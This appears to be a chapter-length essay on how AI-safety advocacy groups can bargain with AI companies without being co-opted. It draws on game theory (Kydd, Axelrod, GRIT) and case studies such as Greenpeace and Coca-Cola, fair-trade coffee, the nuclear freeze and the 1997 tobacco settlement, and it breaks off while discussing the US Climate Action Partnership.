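Threats sometimes make people more determined to resist. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence of this effect, called provocation, and weaker evidence that it arises from concerns about honour, vengeance and reputation.

A provocative tone can raise *c*. An insult doesn't change what a company has to do to comply, but it can make complying humiliating. An executive whom protesters have called a murderer may refuse even an easy request because granting it would look like a confession. A group can reduce the humiliation without praising anyone, for instance by letting the company announce the change in its own words. The experiments did not study people who run AI companies, so whether they react this way is an open question.

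### Costly signals and mutual distrust

Anyone can promise to keep a bargain. A costly signal is an action that a sincere party will take but an insincere one won't, because it would lose too much by doing so. PauseAI sent such a signal when it removed Stop AI's founders.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy parties can overcome distrust by reassuring each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Applying this to the end of the Cold War, he argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's appeals to the United States worked only once Gorbachev backed them with sacrifices, such as withdrawing Soviet troops from Afghanistan.

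*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's model with a two-round game. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Trustworthy players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point for exploiting a partner who cooperates. For untrustworthy players, those two payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 point if exploited, and neither player gains anything if both refuse. The players don't know which kind their partner is. In the first round, all payoffs are multiplied by a number α, which sets the stakes for that round.

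Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player who pretends to be cooperative in the first round gives up α points, whatever the partner does. In return, the player gets a one-in-three chance of taking 2 points from a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth two-thirds of a point on average. Pretending is therefore worthwhile only if α is less than two-thirds.

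A trustworthy player also takes a risk by cooperating in the first round. Cooperating gains α points against a trustworthy partner and loses α against an untrustworthy one, for an average loss of α/3. But it also gives the player a one-in-three chance of a 2-point partnership in the second round, again worth two-thirds of a point on average. The risk is worth taking if α is less than 2. So when α is between two-thirds and 2, trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones don't, and each player can tell from the other's choice whether they are trustworthy.

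In theory, two trustworthy parties can always find a gesture of the right size, however suspicious they are. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Medium stakes did work best. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% were, but few people took the risk of cooperating.

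Distrust reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at medium stakes. Advocates and AI developers often start with at least that much suspicion, so a well-chosen gesture may still fail.

In Kydd's game, trustworthy players want the same thing and fail to get it only because they doubt each other. But a group that wants frontier development halted has a real conflict with a company that wants to continue, and no honest signal can remove it. The group can still show that it will do what it said it would once the company meets a demand.

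A friendly remark to the press doesn't show that a group will keep its word, because a group that planned to break its word could make the same remark. Disbanding a local chapter would be too risky, since the company could then ignore its side of the bargain. Calling off a well-advertised demonstration after the company has met the demand behind it is more convincing than a remark and less risky than disbanding a chapter. The group loses publicity and annoys some volunteers, but it can organise another demonstration.

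Pauly notes that a promise without any guarantee can still win more cooperation than no promise at all. A group with no record of keeping promises can start with a clear written offer, which at least gives the company a way to test whether the group keeps its word.

### Small steps and answering in kind

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an alternative to war or surrender between the nuclear powers, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side begins by announcing a small conciliatory step, saying that it is part of a deliberate policy, and inviting the other side to respond however it chooses. It then takes the step on schedule and in a form the other side can verify, even if the other side has promised nothing. It makes larger concessions only if the other side reciprocates, and it keeps enough strength throughout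 to retaliate if the other side takes advantage.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and found broad support for these steps. In simple games, people tended to cooperate more with a partner who announced a cooperative move and then made it, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. In most of these studies, strangers played for points, with far less at stake than a company's future.

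In one laboratory game, players imposed penalties on a programmed opponent, which then began to send them honest promises to cooperate. Players cooperated more at first if the opponent had retaliated with equal penalties. This effect soon faded, perhaps because the opponent never punished players who exploited its promised cooperation.

An advocacy group could follow Osgood by announcing that it will hold no protests at a company for two weeks while the company considers a request, and that protests will resume on a stated date. Without a date, executives may take the quiet as a sign that the campaign is losing energy, which would lower *q* just as empty praise does. However, Osgood had in mind two governments that could do each other great harm and both wanted relief. A company that barely notices a campaign has little reason to offer anything in return for two weeks without protests.

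Political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments are better known, and people often cite them as proof that cooperation pays. Around 1980, he invited experts to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored nothing. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won.

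Robert Axelrod concluded from his prisoner's dilemma tournaments that successful programs tended not to defect first, and that they punished defection promptly, forgave it afterwards and were easy for opponents to understand. Advocates can use some of this. A group that responds to each broken promise, and returns to its earlier terms when the company makes amends, is easier to deal with than an unpredictable one.

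Axelrod's tournaments don't show that being nice wins concessions. Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It won by doing fairly well against many programs, and its success depended on which programs people entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving rule, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished well down the list because other programs exploited it.

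Each program also knew exactly what its opponent had done. Advocates and companies often disagree about whether a promise has been kept, and with Tit for Tat a single misunderstanding can set off a long exchange of retaliation. The players in Axelrod's game also had equal power and faced the same choice hundreds of times. A developer can help or hurt a small protest group far more than the group can help or hurt it, and some of the developer's decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed.

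### Where the rule breaks down

The most obvious difficulty is that the demand may be too large. If a company is certain that a campaign will last forever without a concession and end immediately with one, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the limit is *d*. No campaign can win a concession that would cost the company more than the damage the campaign can do. If a campaign can do 100 units of damage and stopping AI development would cost a company 10,000, even a perfect assurance won't persuade the company to stop. Pauly remarks that targets "do not commit suicide for fear of death", and treats excessive demands as a separate cause of failure.

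Advocates of a pause can ask for smaller steps instead, such as support for a treaty. But a company might grant several minor requests because they don't affect its main business.

A company that slows down alone may also lose customers and researchers to competitors that keep going. Even if an advocacy group promises to leave the company alone, it cannot guarantee that competitors will slow down too.

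A group also controls only its own share of the pressure. Suppose several groups cause the 100 units of damage, and one of them causes 40. With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.8, that group can win a concession worth up to 28, while a united campaign could win one worth up to 70. The other groups will keep protesting after the settlement, and may protest harder if they see it as a betrayal.

The problem is old. In 1757, a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in present-day New York State, and agreed to let the soldiers leave. France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles expecting plunder and had no part in the terms, Pauly writes, and they attacked the retreating column. The British later used the attack to justify vicious reprisals.

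Pauly advises bringing potential spoilers into the agreement, compensating them or keeping them out of the way. Advocacy groups can't do much of this to one another, but they can agree beforehand on one demand or tell the company honestly which groups they speak for. Radicals may make a moderate group look more reasonable (the radical flank effect), but this benefit must be weighed against the company's fear that the radicals will keep campaigning whatever it does.

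Finally, *c* and *d* can differ among the people within a company. Protesters at the door may upset staff who already have doubts about their work, while investors care more about how fast the company grows. Executives may worry most about losing control of the company or looking weak. Schelling made a similar point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs frightened people in the streets, but they were mainly a source of disruption for Churchill, who was not going to change his decisions out of fear of a few casualties.

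A campaign can do a lot of harm to people who have no power to grant its demand. It is more likely to succeed if those people can pass the pressure on to the decision-maker, for example by threatening to resign, or if the campaign finds out who the decision-maker is and what that person wants to avoid. Assurances may also help inside the company. An engineer who wants to give evaluators more access will find it easier to persuade her superiors if she can show them a written statement of which protests would end as a result.

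## How movements get absorbed by the organisations they challenge

The rule for when a company concedes assumes that months of talks don't change what a group wants. Elmore and Alfour expect contact to change the advocates first. The study that made the term "co-optation" famous found that contact can also change the organisation that invites outsiders in.

### Sharing power and sharing burdens

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor part of the South. Its leaders said they worked through local institutions and alongside the people of the valley, and Selznick studied what this meant in practice. He used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat.

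Sometimes the organisation gives outsiders a title, a place at meetings and part of the work, while its own staff still make the decisions. Selznick thought the TVA had done this with the county farmers' associations that helped to run its fertiliser programme.

The TVA treated the state agricultural colleges differently. They had the backing of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for better-off farmers, so they could do the TVA real harm. The TVA let them run much of its farm programme, and Selznick found that it also adopted their positions. It sided with them against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

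Contact changed the Tennessee Valley Authority a great deal only when the other side could threaten it. An advocacy group that an AI company invites onto an advisory board can ask whether the company would go ahead even if the group opposed a decision. If it would, the group is sharing the blame for decisions it cannot stop.

Selznick studied one agency, and historians can read its record in other ways. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, explains the TVA's early development through political conflicts within the New Deal and "ruthless domination". On that account, the colleges may have won their influence through conflict, before the cooperation began. The farmers' associations would still have had duties but no power.

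### What happened to 53 protest groups

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) allows a rough estimate of how often absorption happens. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. To qualify, a group had to be trying to organise unorganised people and to want something from an opponent outside its own following.

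He measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a valid representative of a legitimate set of interests, for example by negotiating with it. It won new advantages if, during the challenge or soon after, the people it spoke for gained benefits the group had sought. Combining the two measures gives four outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
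| Acceptance | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| No acceptance | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Absorption, the top right-hand cell, means that the opponent recognises the group but gives it nothing else. It was the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, so only 5 were absorbed. Of the 28 groups that did not win acceptance, 6 still won new advantages. This is preemption, where an opponent grants some of what a group wants without recognising it. Something similar happened to the Townsend Movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for a pension of $200 a month. It never got its pension plan, but the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* says it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935.

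These figures are evidence against the idea that recognition usually neutralises a movement, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. An opponent may recognise a group because the group is already strong enough to win. Trade unions also made up a large part of the sample. When an employer recognises a union, the next step is normally a contract on pay, so acceptance and advantages tend to arrive together. An AI safety group that gets a meeting at OpenAI can't expect a similar contract to follow.

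Gamson's measures could also miss some absorption. If a group cut its demands to please its opponent and then won what was left, the outcome might still count as a full response. Goldstone (2004) pointed out in *More social movements or fewer?* that Gamson treated gaining an insider's standing as a success even if the group had won no change in policy. Elmore would call that result a failure.

#### Easier to meet, no likelier to win

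Gamson found that groups did better if they had a single issue, a central leadership and formal rules, and if they avoided splits. He also linked success to using what he called constraints, actions such as strikes that make things difficult for the opponent. Groups that wanted to remove their opponent did worse than groups that wanted something from it.

Gamson published his data, and other sociologists used it to check his conclusions. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews their work. Steedly and Foley reanalysed the data with methods that could separate the effects of different factors. They found that the best predictor of success was not trying to displace the opponent, followed by having many allies, avoiding splits, limiting demands and being willing to use sanctions. Frey and colleagues also found that groups were less likely to win new advantages if they tried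 to displace their opponents or split internally.

Mirowsky and Ross's reanalysis found that a central leadership and a bureaucratic structure helped groups win acceptance but did not help them win new advantages. The textbook chapter suggests that such groups have identifiable leaders an opponent can talk to. If the same pattern holds for AI, a safety group that hires a policy director and opens a Washington office should expect more meetings but shouldn't take them as a sign that concessions will follow.

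The finding about displacement is awkward for both camps. A permanent ban on superintelligence would end a frontier developer's main project, so Stop AI resembles the groups that usually lost. Limited goals are associated with success, but absorption also produces them. Outsiders can't tell whether a group dropped a demand like Stop AI's because it couldn't win or because its members had grown fond of the company.

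Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge to Gamson in 1980, when he reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether groups succeeded, and that broad national crises mattered instead. If he was right, advocates have spent too much energy arguing about whether to be friendly, and should make sure they have a proposal ready when a crisis comes. Gamson and others disputed his methods, and 53 groups are too few to settle the matter. The sociologist Morris Zelditch also noted that the groups were not independent of one another, so one group's success may have depended on what happened to another in the sample.

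### Who pays the staff

Gamson's data show how often groups won acceptance and nothing else, but not how this happens. *Poor People's Movements*, by Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, offers an explanation based on protest during the Great Depression and the civil rights and welfare rights movements. Piven and Cloward argue that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions that depend on their cooperation, as strikers do. Their leaders then try to build permanent organisations, which need money. Wealthy and powerful people will supply it, but only as long as the organisation restrains protest.

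A movement can be absorbed without anyone being corrupt. The textbook chapter describes a peace group its author once worked for, whose one paid employee spent most of his time raising money, most of which went on his own salary. Such a group has little time left to challenge other organisations.

Marshall Ganz, who studied the United Farm Workers union, concluded that leaders make better strategic decisions when they have to answer to their members. Regular, open meetings help, as does raising at least part of the money from the people the group represents. AI safety groups can copy the meetings more easily than the funding, because the people they hope to protect include everyone alive, most of whom have never heard of these groups.

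Doing without professional staff would also have disadvantages. Suzanne Staggenborg's study of the American abortion rights movement found that groups with permanent staff lasted longer and made better use of political opportunities. Other studies credit formal organisations with preserving a movement's gains. A volunteer group may be harder to absorb, but it may also be less able to notice when a company quietly drops a promise years later.

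Access and pressure can work together. Cress and Snow studied 15 organisations that campaigned for homeless people in several American cities. The successful ones had either combined disruption with allies on the city council, or used quieter tactics in cities with a record of responding to homelessness. But a city council answers to voters, and few outsiders have comparable power over a company.

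### Greenpeace and Coca-Cola

Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) examines how firms co-opt movements and how movements reform firms. It focuses on Greenpeace's dispute with Coca-Cola over refrigerators, in which the campaigners cooperated with the company and protested against it at the same time.

*Chilling with Greenpeace, From the Inside Out* (Hartman and Stafford, 2006) describes how Greenpeace Australia began by cooperating with the Sydney Olympics. It helped to write environmental guidelines for the 2000 Games and in 1993 joined the committee bidding to host them. It continued to criticise its partners, and every 100 days it published a report card that praised progress, listed failures and suggested remedies. When Greenpeace found builders using PVC pipes, which the guidelines forbade, and the organisers refused to act, 25 activists dug up the pipes and left them at the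 door of the organisers' headquarters.

By 1998 Greenpeace believed that the organisers and sponsors were also breaking their commitment on refrigerants. It wanted them to avoid HFCs, chemicals that warm the climate, but only 100 of Coca-Cola's 1,800 cooling units at the site used an alternative. In January 2000 it wrote to Coca-Cola's chief executive, offering to collaborate. The company replied that its use of HFCs complied with international rules. Greenpeace then ran advertisements showing polar bears on melting ice with the slogan "Enjoy Climate Change" in Coca-Cola's own lettering, and toured with a giant vending machine that dispensed activists dressed as cans.

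Coca-Cola partly gave way on 28 June. It said it would still use HFCs in Sydney, but by the 2004 Olympics it would stop buying equipment containing them wherever an affordable alternative existed. Greenpeace's website congratulated the company, but Greenpeace kept up the pressure, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, because Coca-Cola had not agreed to a timetable for a complete phase-out. Greenpeace later awarded the Sydney Games only a bronze medal for their environmental record.

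More concessions followed slowly. In 2007 Coca-Cola promised HFC-free coolers and vending machines at all official venues of the Beijing Games (Greenpeace, 2007). It also agreed to phase out HFC units worldwide by 2015 (Commons Library, *Greenpeace pressures Coca-Cola to phase out HFC refrigeration for Olympic Games*). A press release carried by Common Dreams (2009) traced one of the company's later commitments to discussions that began before the Sydney Games. Coca-Cola seems to agree that the campaign led to these concessions. Harvard's Belfer Center reported that Jeff Seabright, a Coca-Cola vice president, said of the protest that "it was that moment at Sydney that brought us together".

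Several things protected Greenpeace from absorption. Everyone had agreed on the guidelines before the quarrel, so Greenpeace could check Coca-Cola's conduct against a written standard, and it did the checking itself. Greenpeace takes no donations from companies, so its staff did not depend on Coca-Cola for their salaries. It also remained willing to attack firms it was working with. While it was helping the food company Unilever change its freezers, it was also protesting against Unilever's use of genetically modified ingredients.

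Greenpeace was less careful with Foron, the struggling East German manufacturer that built the first refrigerators of the kind Greenpeace wanted. It gave the company a $17,000 contract for ten prototypes. Campaigners met Foron's technicians ten or twelve times but didn't inspect its factory until the campaign was at its height. They then found all sorts of environmental problems there, after Greenpeace had already publicly endorsed Foron's products. Some of Greenpeace's international staff had thought the deal a sell-out from the start, and outside critics accused the organisation of "abandoning boats for suits".

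Hartman and Stafford relied mainly on interviews with four architects of the strategy, who had reason to think it had worked. Even so, the outcome is hard to describe as absorption, because Coca-Cola's commitments grew over the following decade. But Coca-Cola, like the companies in Johnston's farming campaigns, could comply and keep its main business, so the case is a poor model for demanding a pause.

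### Fair-trade coffee

Daniel Jaffee's "Weak Coffee" (2012) describes a movement that was less well protected. Fair-trade certifiers let a company put their label on its coffee if the company meets their standards, which include paying farmers a minimum price. Campaigners wanted big firms to take part because small, committed roasters could buy only a limited amount of coffee.

In 2000, the campaign group Global Exchange planned protests at Starbucks shops in around 30 American cities. Days beforehand, Starbucks agreed to sell fair-trade coffee, and the group called the protests off. By the standards of bargaining theory, this was a model campaign, because the group made a clear demand and kept its promise to stop. But the agreement left Starbucks free to decide how much to buy, and at first fair-trade coffee made up only about 1% of its purchases. Starbucks could use the label to improve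 its reputation while buying nearly all its coffee as before. Roasters that sold only fair-trade coffee were furious, and some later left the certification system.

Jaffee examined the fair trade movement's relations with Starbucks and Nestlé. He concluded that the movement had partly succeeded in making a market follow social rules, and that large companies had then weakened those rules. He argued that when a movement works through labels, co-optation happens mainly in the standards. A company that can get the certifier to require less doesn't have to win over the activists.

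The American certifier charged fees based on how much coffee carried its label, so one large customer was worth more to it than dozens of small, strict ones. In 2011 it announced that it would leave the international fair-trade system, and it then certified coffee from large plantations, which the system had excluded in favour of small farmers' cooperatives. Its defenders made the reasonable argument that plantation workers were also poor and deserved the benefits. The decision also greatly increased the amount of coffee on which the certifier could charge fees.

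Farmers did receive some extra money, so by Gamson's measure the movement won new advantages. Its mistake was to settle without fixing a quantity or keeping control of the standard. A body that certified AI models as safe and depended on fees from their developers would face the same temptation to relax its standard. Advocates could reduce that temptation by funding the certifier some other way, or by requiring public consent before any relaxation.

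### The nuclear freeze

A government can absorb a movement by adopting its language. In 1980, the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a verifiable freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race. Voters supported a freeze that year in most of the states that put it on the ballot.

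The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983. Supporters had accepted an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, and the resolution did not bind the president. Later that month, the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile.

President Reagan at first suggested that foreign agents were manipulating the movement. His administration then said it wanted deep cuts, which it argued were better than a freeze, and called its negotiations with Moscow the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks. In 1983 Reagan proposed a missile defence system that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He was now promising voters who feared nuclear war that he would remove the danger, while he kept building missiles.

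In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer interprets the decline of the nuclear freeze campaign as a case of absorption. Sympathetic members of Congress took up the freeze and made it vague enough that politicians could support both it and new weapons. Activists put their efforts into lobbying and elections, and the Reagan administration's return to arms control made their warnings seem less urgent. The movement gained access to politicians and better rhetoric from them, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its nuclear arsenal.

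The rival view is that the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control. The textbook chapter, which follows a 1993 account by Joseph, argues that broad public support for arms control made Reagan's hostility to the Soviet Union politically damaging. The freeze campaign put arms control on his agenda, and the negotiations eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed an entire class of missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons would have.

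Judging by the dates, the American campaign deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. Talks on those missiles opened in November 1981, before the campaign peaked and when protests in Western Europe were already very large. The treaty came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. By then American activists had lost much of their audience, because public attention had moved to the economy by the 1984 election.

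Both accounts could be right. Politicians may have taken over the movement's language and left its organisations with little to do, and the same language may have made it harder for Reagan to avoid negotiating. If so, a movement that has lost control of its message can still affect policy, but its members can't count on that and won't decide what the policy is. The MX vote was a better guide to what the House would do than the resolution it had passed a few weeks before. When AI companies talk about slowing down, the nearest equivalent to the MX vote would be their spending on new computing power.

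### Signs of absorption

A group's members are poor judges of their own independence, because someone who has gradually changed sides may feel only better informed. These signs are visible from outside, but each can have an innocent explanation, so they are more worrying in combination.

1. Demands shrink before talks begin. Greenpeace accepted less than it wanted from Coca-Cola, but it got a commitment in return and kept asking for the rest. A group that drops a demand just to obtain a meeting has given something up for nothing. Anyone can check this by comparing what it asked for publicly before and after its first contact with the company. Critics of the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of environmental groups and large companies, accused the environmental groups of conceding too much in this way.

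2. Funding or jobs come from the target. The fair-trade certifier shows that a body can depend on companies even when it exists to police them. Its share of income from those companies is one measure, and another is how many of its senior staff go on to work for them. Complaints about the ties between AI safety and the AI companies are mostly about this sign.

3. Criticism goes private. A group may have good reasons to raise a problem quietly first, such as giving a company time to fix a security flaw. It should worry if it no longer publishes the kind of fault it would have published a year earlier. Greenpeace's report cards are a useful precaution, because a fixed schedule makes silence easy to notice.

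4. The group measures success by access. Its annual report lists meetings, panels and invitations, and says little about what any company did differently afterwards. This is Gamson's acceptance without new advantages, and it can happen to groups that never speak to a company. ControlAI's count of the lawmakers it has briefed is also a measure of access.

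## Negotiated laws on tobacco and climate

Greenpeace could settle with Coca-Cola because a single company can change its own refrigerators. Advocates who want to change a whole industry usually need a law, and they must either fight the industry over that law or first agree with the industry on its terms. American health campaigners faced this choice over tobacco in 1997, and environmental groups did over climate change a decade later. In both cases some advocates helped negotiate a detailed plan, which then failed in the Senate.

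### The tobacco deal of June 1997

By 1997, American tobacco companies faced state lawsuits and federal regulation. Redhead and Austin-Lane (1998), in *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress*, counted 41 states that had sued since 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In August 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, nicotine, and issued rules on selling and advertising them to young people. The following April, a federal judge ruled that the agency could regulate tobacco but not its advertising. President Clinton (1997), in his *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, said these victories had forced the companies to negotiate.

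That same month, the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met state attorneys general and trial lawyers in secret at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids also attended. According to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of Michael Pertschuk's book *Smoke in Their Eyes*, the negotiators had chosen Myers as an honest broker who could represent the public health community. He had doubts about taking part, but thought he might never get another chance to win so much from the companies.

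The negotiators announced their deal on 20 June. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, and $15 billion a year after that. The deal, printed in full in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), would have banned outdoor advertising, Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man. It would have set a target of cutting underage smoking by 60% within ten years, with a penalty of up to $2 billion a year if the industry missed it. It would also have confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco. The agency could have made companies reduce nicotine gradually, but could not have made them eliminate it for at least 12 years.

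In return, the deal would have ended the states' lawsuits and all class actions, in which many smokers sue together, and barred new ones. Individuals could still have sued, but they could not have won punitive damages for the companies' past conduct. The deal would also have capped the companies' total damages in any year at a third of their annual payment, or about $5 billion once the payments reached their full size.

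This legal protection was the assurance that accompanied the threat of lawsuits. In exchange, the companies were willing to waive by contract their constitutional right to free speech, which might otherwise have kept Congress from imposing some of the advertising limits.

### Opposition from within the movement

Many of Myers's colleagues were furious. Washington Monthly describes two groups of opponents. The first, led by Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the industry's lobbyists would win any deal made in Washington. They wanted to bankrupt the companies and preferred to work for state and local laws. The other group included C. Everett Koop, a former US surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had run the FDA when it issued its tobacco rules. They believed Congress could pass a good law but wanted much tougher terms.

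Kessler objected to the section on nicotine, under which the FDA could require a reduction only after going through a formal hearing process and showing that the change would not create a significant black market. The Daily Bruin (1997) quoted him as saying that this could make regulating nicotine "almost impossible". Critics also thought the payments were too small. Redhead and Austin-Lane estimated that they would raise the price of a pack by about 62 cents, while health groups and the president wanted at least $1.50 to discourage teenagers. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker pointed out that tobacco shares had risen when the deal came out. This suggests investors thought the companies had done well, although shareholders can also gain from an end to uncertainty when the terms are harsh.

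Some of the criticism was personal. Protesters picketed Myers's centre with "wanted" posters of him and a colleague, and claimed that it expected to make millions from administering the settlement money. It had no such plan, and later promised to refuse the money. But Myers had made the suspicion worse by not telling important health advocates what was happening in the talks. One activist told Pertschuk that when Myers's centre said nothing, Glantz "filled the void".

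### How the McCain bill died

The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain introduced a bill that followed the deal closely, then made the bill much tougher. By the time his committee approved it by 19 votes to 1, on 1 April 1998, the cost to the companies had risen to about $516 billion over 25 years, according to Time's *Up in Smoke*. The bill no longer gave the companies broad legal protection, only a limit of $8 billion a year on damages.

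The companies withdrew their support, saying the bill would bankrupt them. The Los Angeles Times' *Smiles in a Smoky Room* (1998) reported that they spent $40 million in three months to defeat it, with advertisements attacking it as a tax increase. In May the Senate removed even the limit on damages. Media Awareness Project's *Tobacco Bill Suffers Setback Over Liability-Limit Vote*, a copy of a newspaper report, describes an alliance on this vote between liberal Democrats angry with the companies and conservative Republicans who wanted to wreck the bill. Senators then added tax cuts and anti-drug programmes. On 17 June, a motion to end debate won 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed.

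In the rule for when a company concedes, McCain's bill raised *c*, the cost of agreeing, by about 40% and lowered *p*, the chance that the lawsuits would stop. Congress can pass a law without an industry's consent, but this bill was so close to passing that an industry with $40 million to spend may have defeated it.

Pertschuk, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, mainly blamed his own side. He wrote in his book that the movement's leaders were "heroes all" but "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". According to Publishers Weekly's summary, he concluded that they dealt the "killing blows". He was defending his friend Myers, who at the time had blamed the tobacco industry's campaign contributions, as reported in CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote*. Myers's organisation found that senators who opposed the bill had taken far more tobacco money,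 though companies also tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them.

### What the later agreements kept

By the end of 1998, 46 states had settled their lawsuits through the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need congressional approval. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to stop many kinds of marketing that appealed to young people. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls it a "much watered-down" version of the earlier deal. The agreement gave the FDA no powers, and states spent much of the money on things like filling potholes and balancing their budgets.

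The FDA lost its existing authority over tobacco when an appeals court ruled against it in August 1998, two months after the McCain bill died. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2000. Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in June 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Philip Morris endorsed.

| | June 1997 deal | McCain bill | Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | Tobacco Control Act, 2009 |
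|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | About $516 billion over 25 years | $206 billion over 25 years | Fees to fund regulation |
| FDA power over nicotine | Reduce it, and eliminate it only after 12 years | Broader than in the 1997 deal | None | Reduce it but not eliminate it |
| Penalty for missing youth smoking targets | Up to $2 billion a year | Up to $7 billion a year, as amended | None | None |
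| Legal protection for companies | No state lawsuits or class actions, and a limit on yearly damages | A limit of $8 billion a year, which the Senate removed | An end to the settling states' lawsuits | None |

### Did refusing the deal cost a decade?

The simplest argument against the hard-liners is that the FDA got its powers in 2009 when it could have had them in about 1998. The 2009 Act is also weaker in one respect than the 1997 deal they rejected. The deal would have let the agency order companies to eliminate nicotine after 12 years, around 2010, but the Act doesn't allow such an order at any time.

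*Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) defended the hard-liners by looking at earlier bargains. In 1965, health advocates won warning labels on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising for 44 years. The labels also helped the companies in court, because they could argue that smokers had been warned. In 1970, advocates and companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. This also ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been obliged to give to anti-smoking messages, which had been influencing people more than the advertisements had.

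Their example of a clear success is the ban on smoking on aeroplanes, which Congress passed in stages from 1988 despite fierce industry opposition. The ban shows that advocates can win without a deal, but it threatened the companies much less than FDA control of their product.

Glantz and colleagues also criticised the 2009 Act. Advocates had settled its basic terms several years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election. The Act gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on a scientific advisory committee, although a court had found that the companies had deceived the public about science for decades. Philip Morris, as the market leader, would benefit from rules that made it harder for the market to change, and could present itself as a company regulated by the FDA. Glantz and colleagues did welcome the graphic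 warning labels and the end of the 1965 restriction on state and local advertising rules.

Congress probably would not have passed the original deal even if health advocates had backed it, which weakens the argument that their refusal caused a decade of delay. Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill that kept the companies' broad legal protection, but it made no progress. Redhead and Austin-Lane wrote that damaging industry documents had made lawmakers less willing to protect the companies. That reluctance would have been a problem whatever Koop and Kessler said. Republican leaders in the House also wanted to weaken any bill that reached them.

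Refusal did preserve the public's right to sue, and the companies got no immunity in 2009. So Glantz's group, who had wanted no deal in Washington, largely got what they wanted. Koop and Kessler's strategy was less successful. They wanted a stronger federal law, but the attempt to pass one removed the companies' reason to cooperate before supporters had enough votes to win without them. Supporters could have kept some legal protection for the companies in the bill until they were sure of 60 votes, though many of them thought protecting the companies from lawsuits was wrong.

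### The US Climate Action Partnership

Environmental groups tried to avoid this kind of conflict by agreeing on a bill with companies before Congress took it up. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) launched in January 2007. Its members, who each paid $100,000 a year, included the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the chief executives of large companies such as Duke Energy. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies buy and sell allowances to emit.

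After two years of talks, 26 companies and five environmental groups published a blueprint for climate legislation in January 2009. Carbon Tax Center's *USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room* (2009) reported that members at the launch would not promise to lobby together for the whole plan. They had also not decided whether a national law should override state climate rules.

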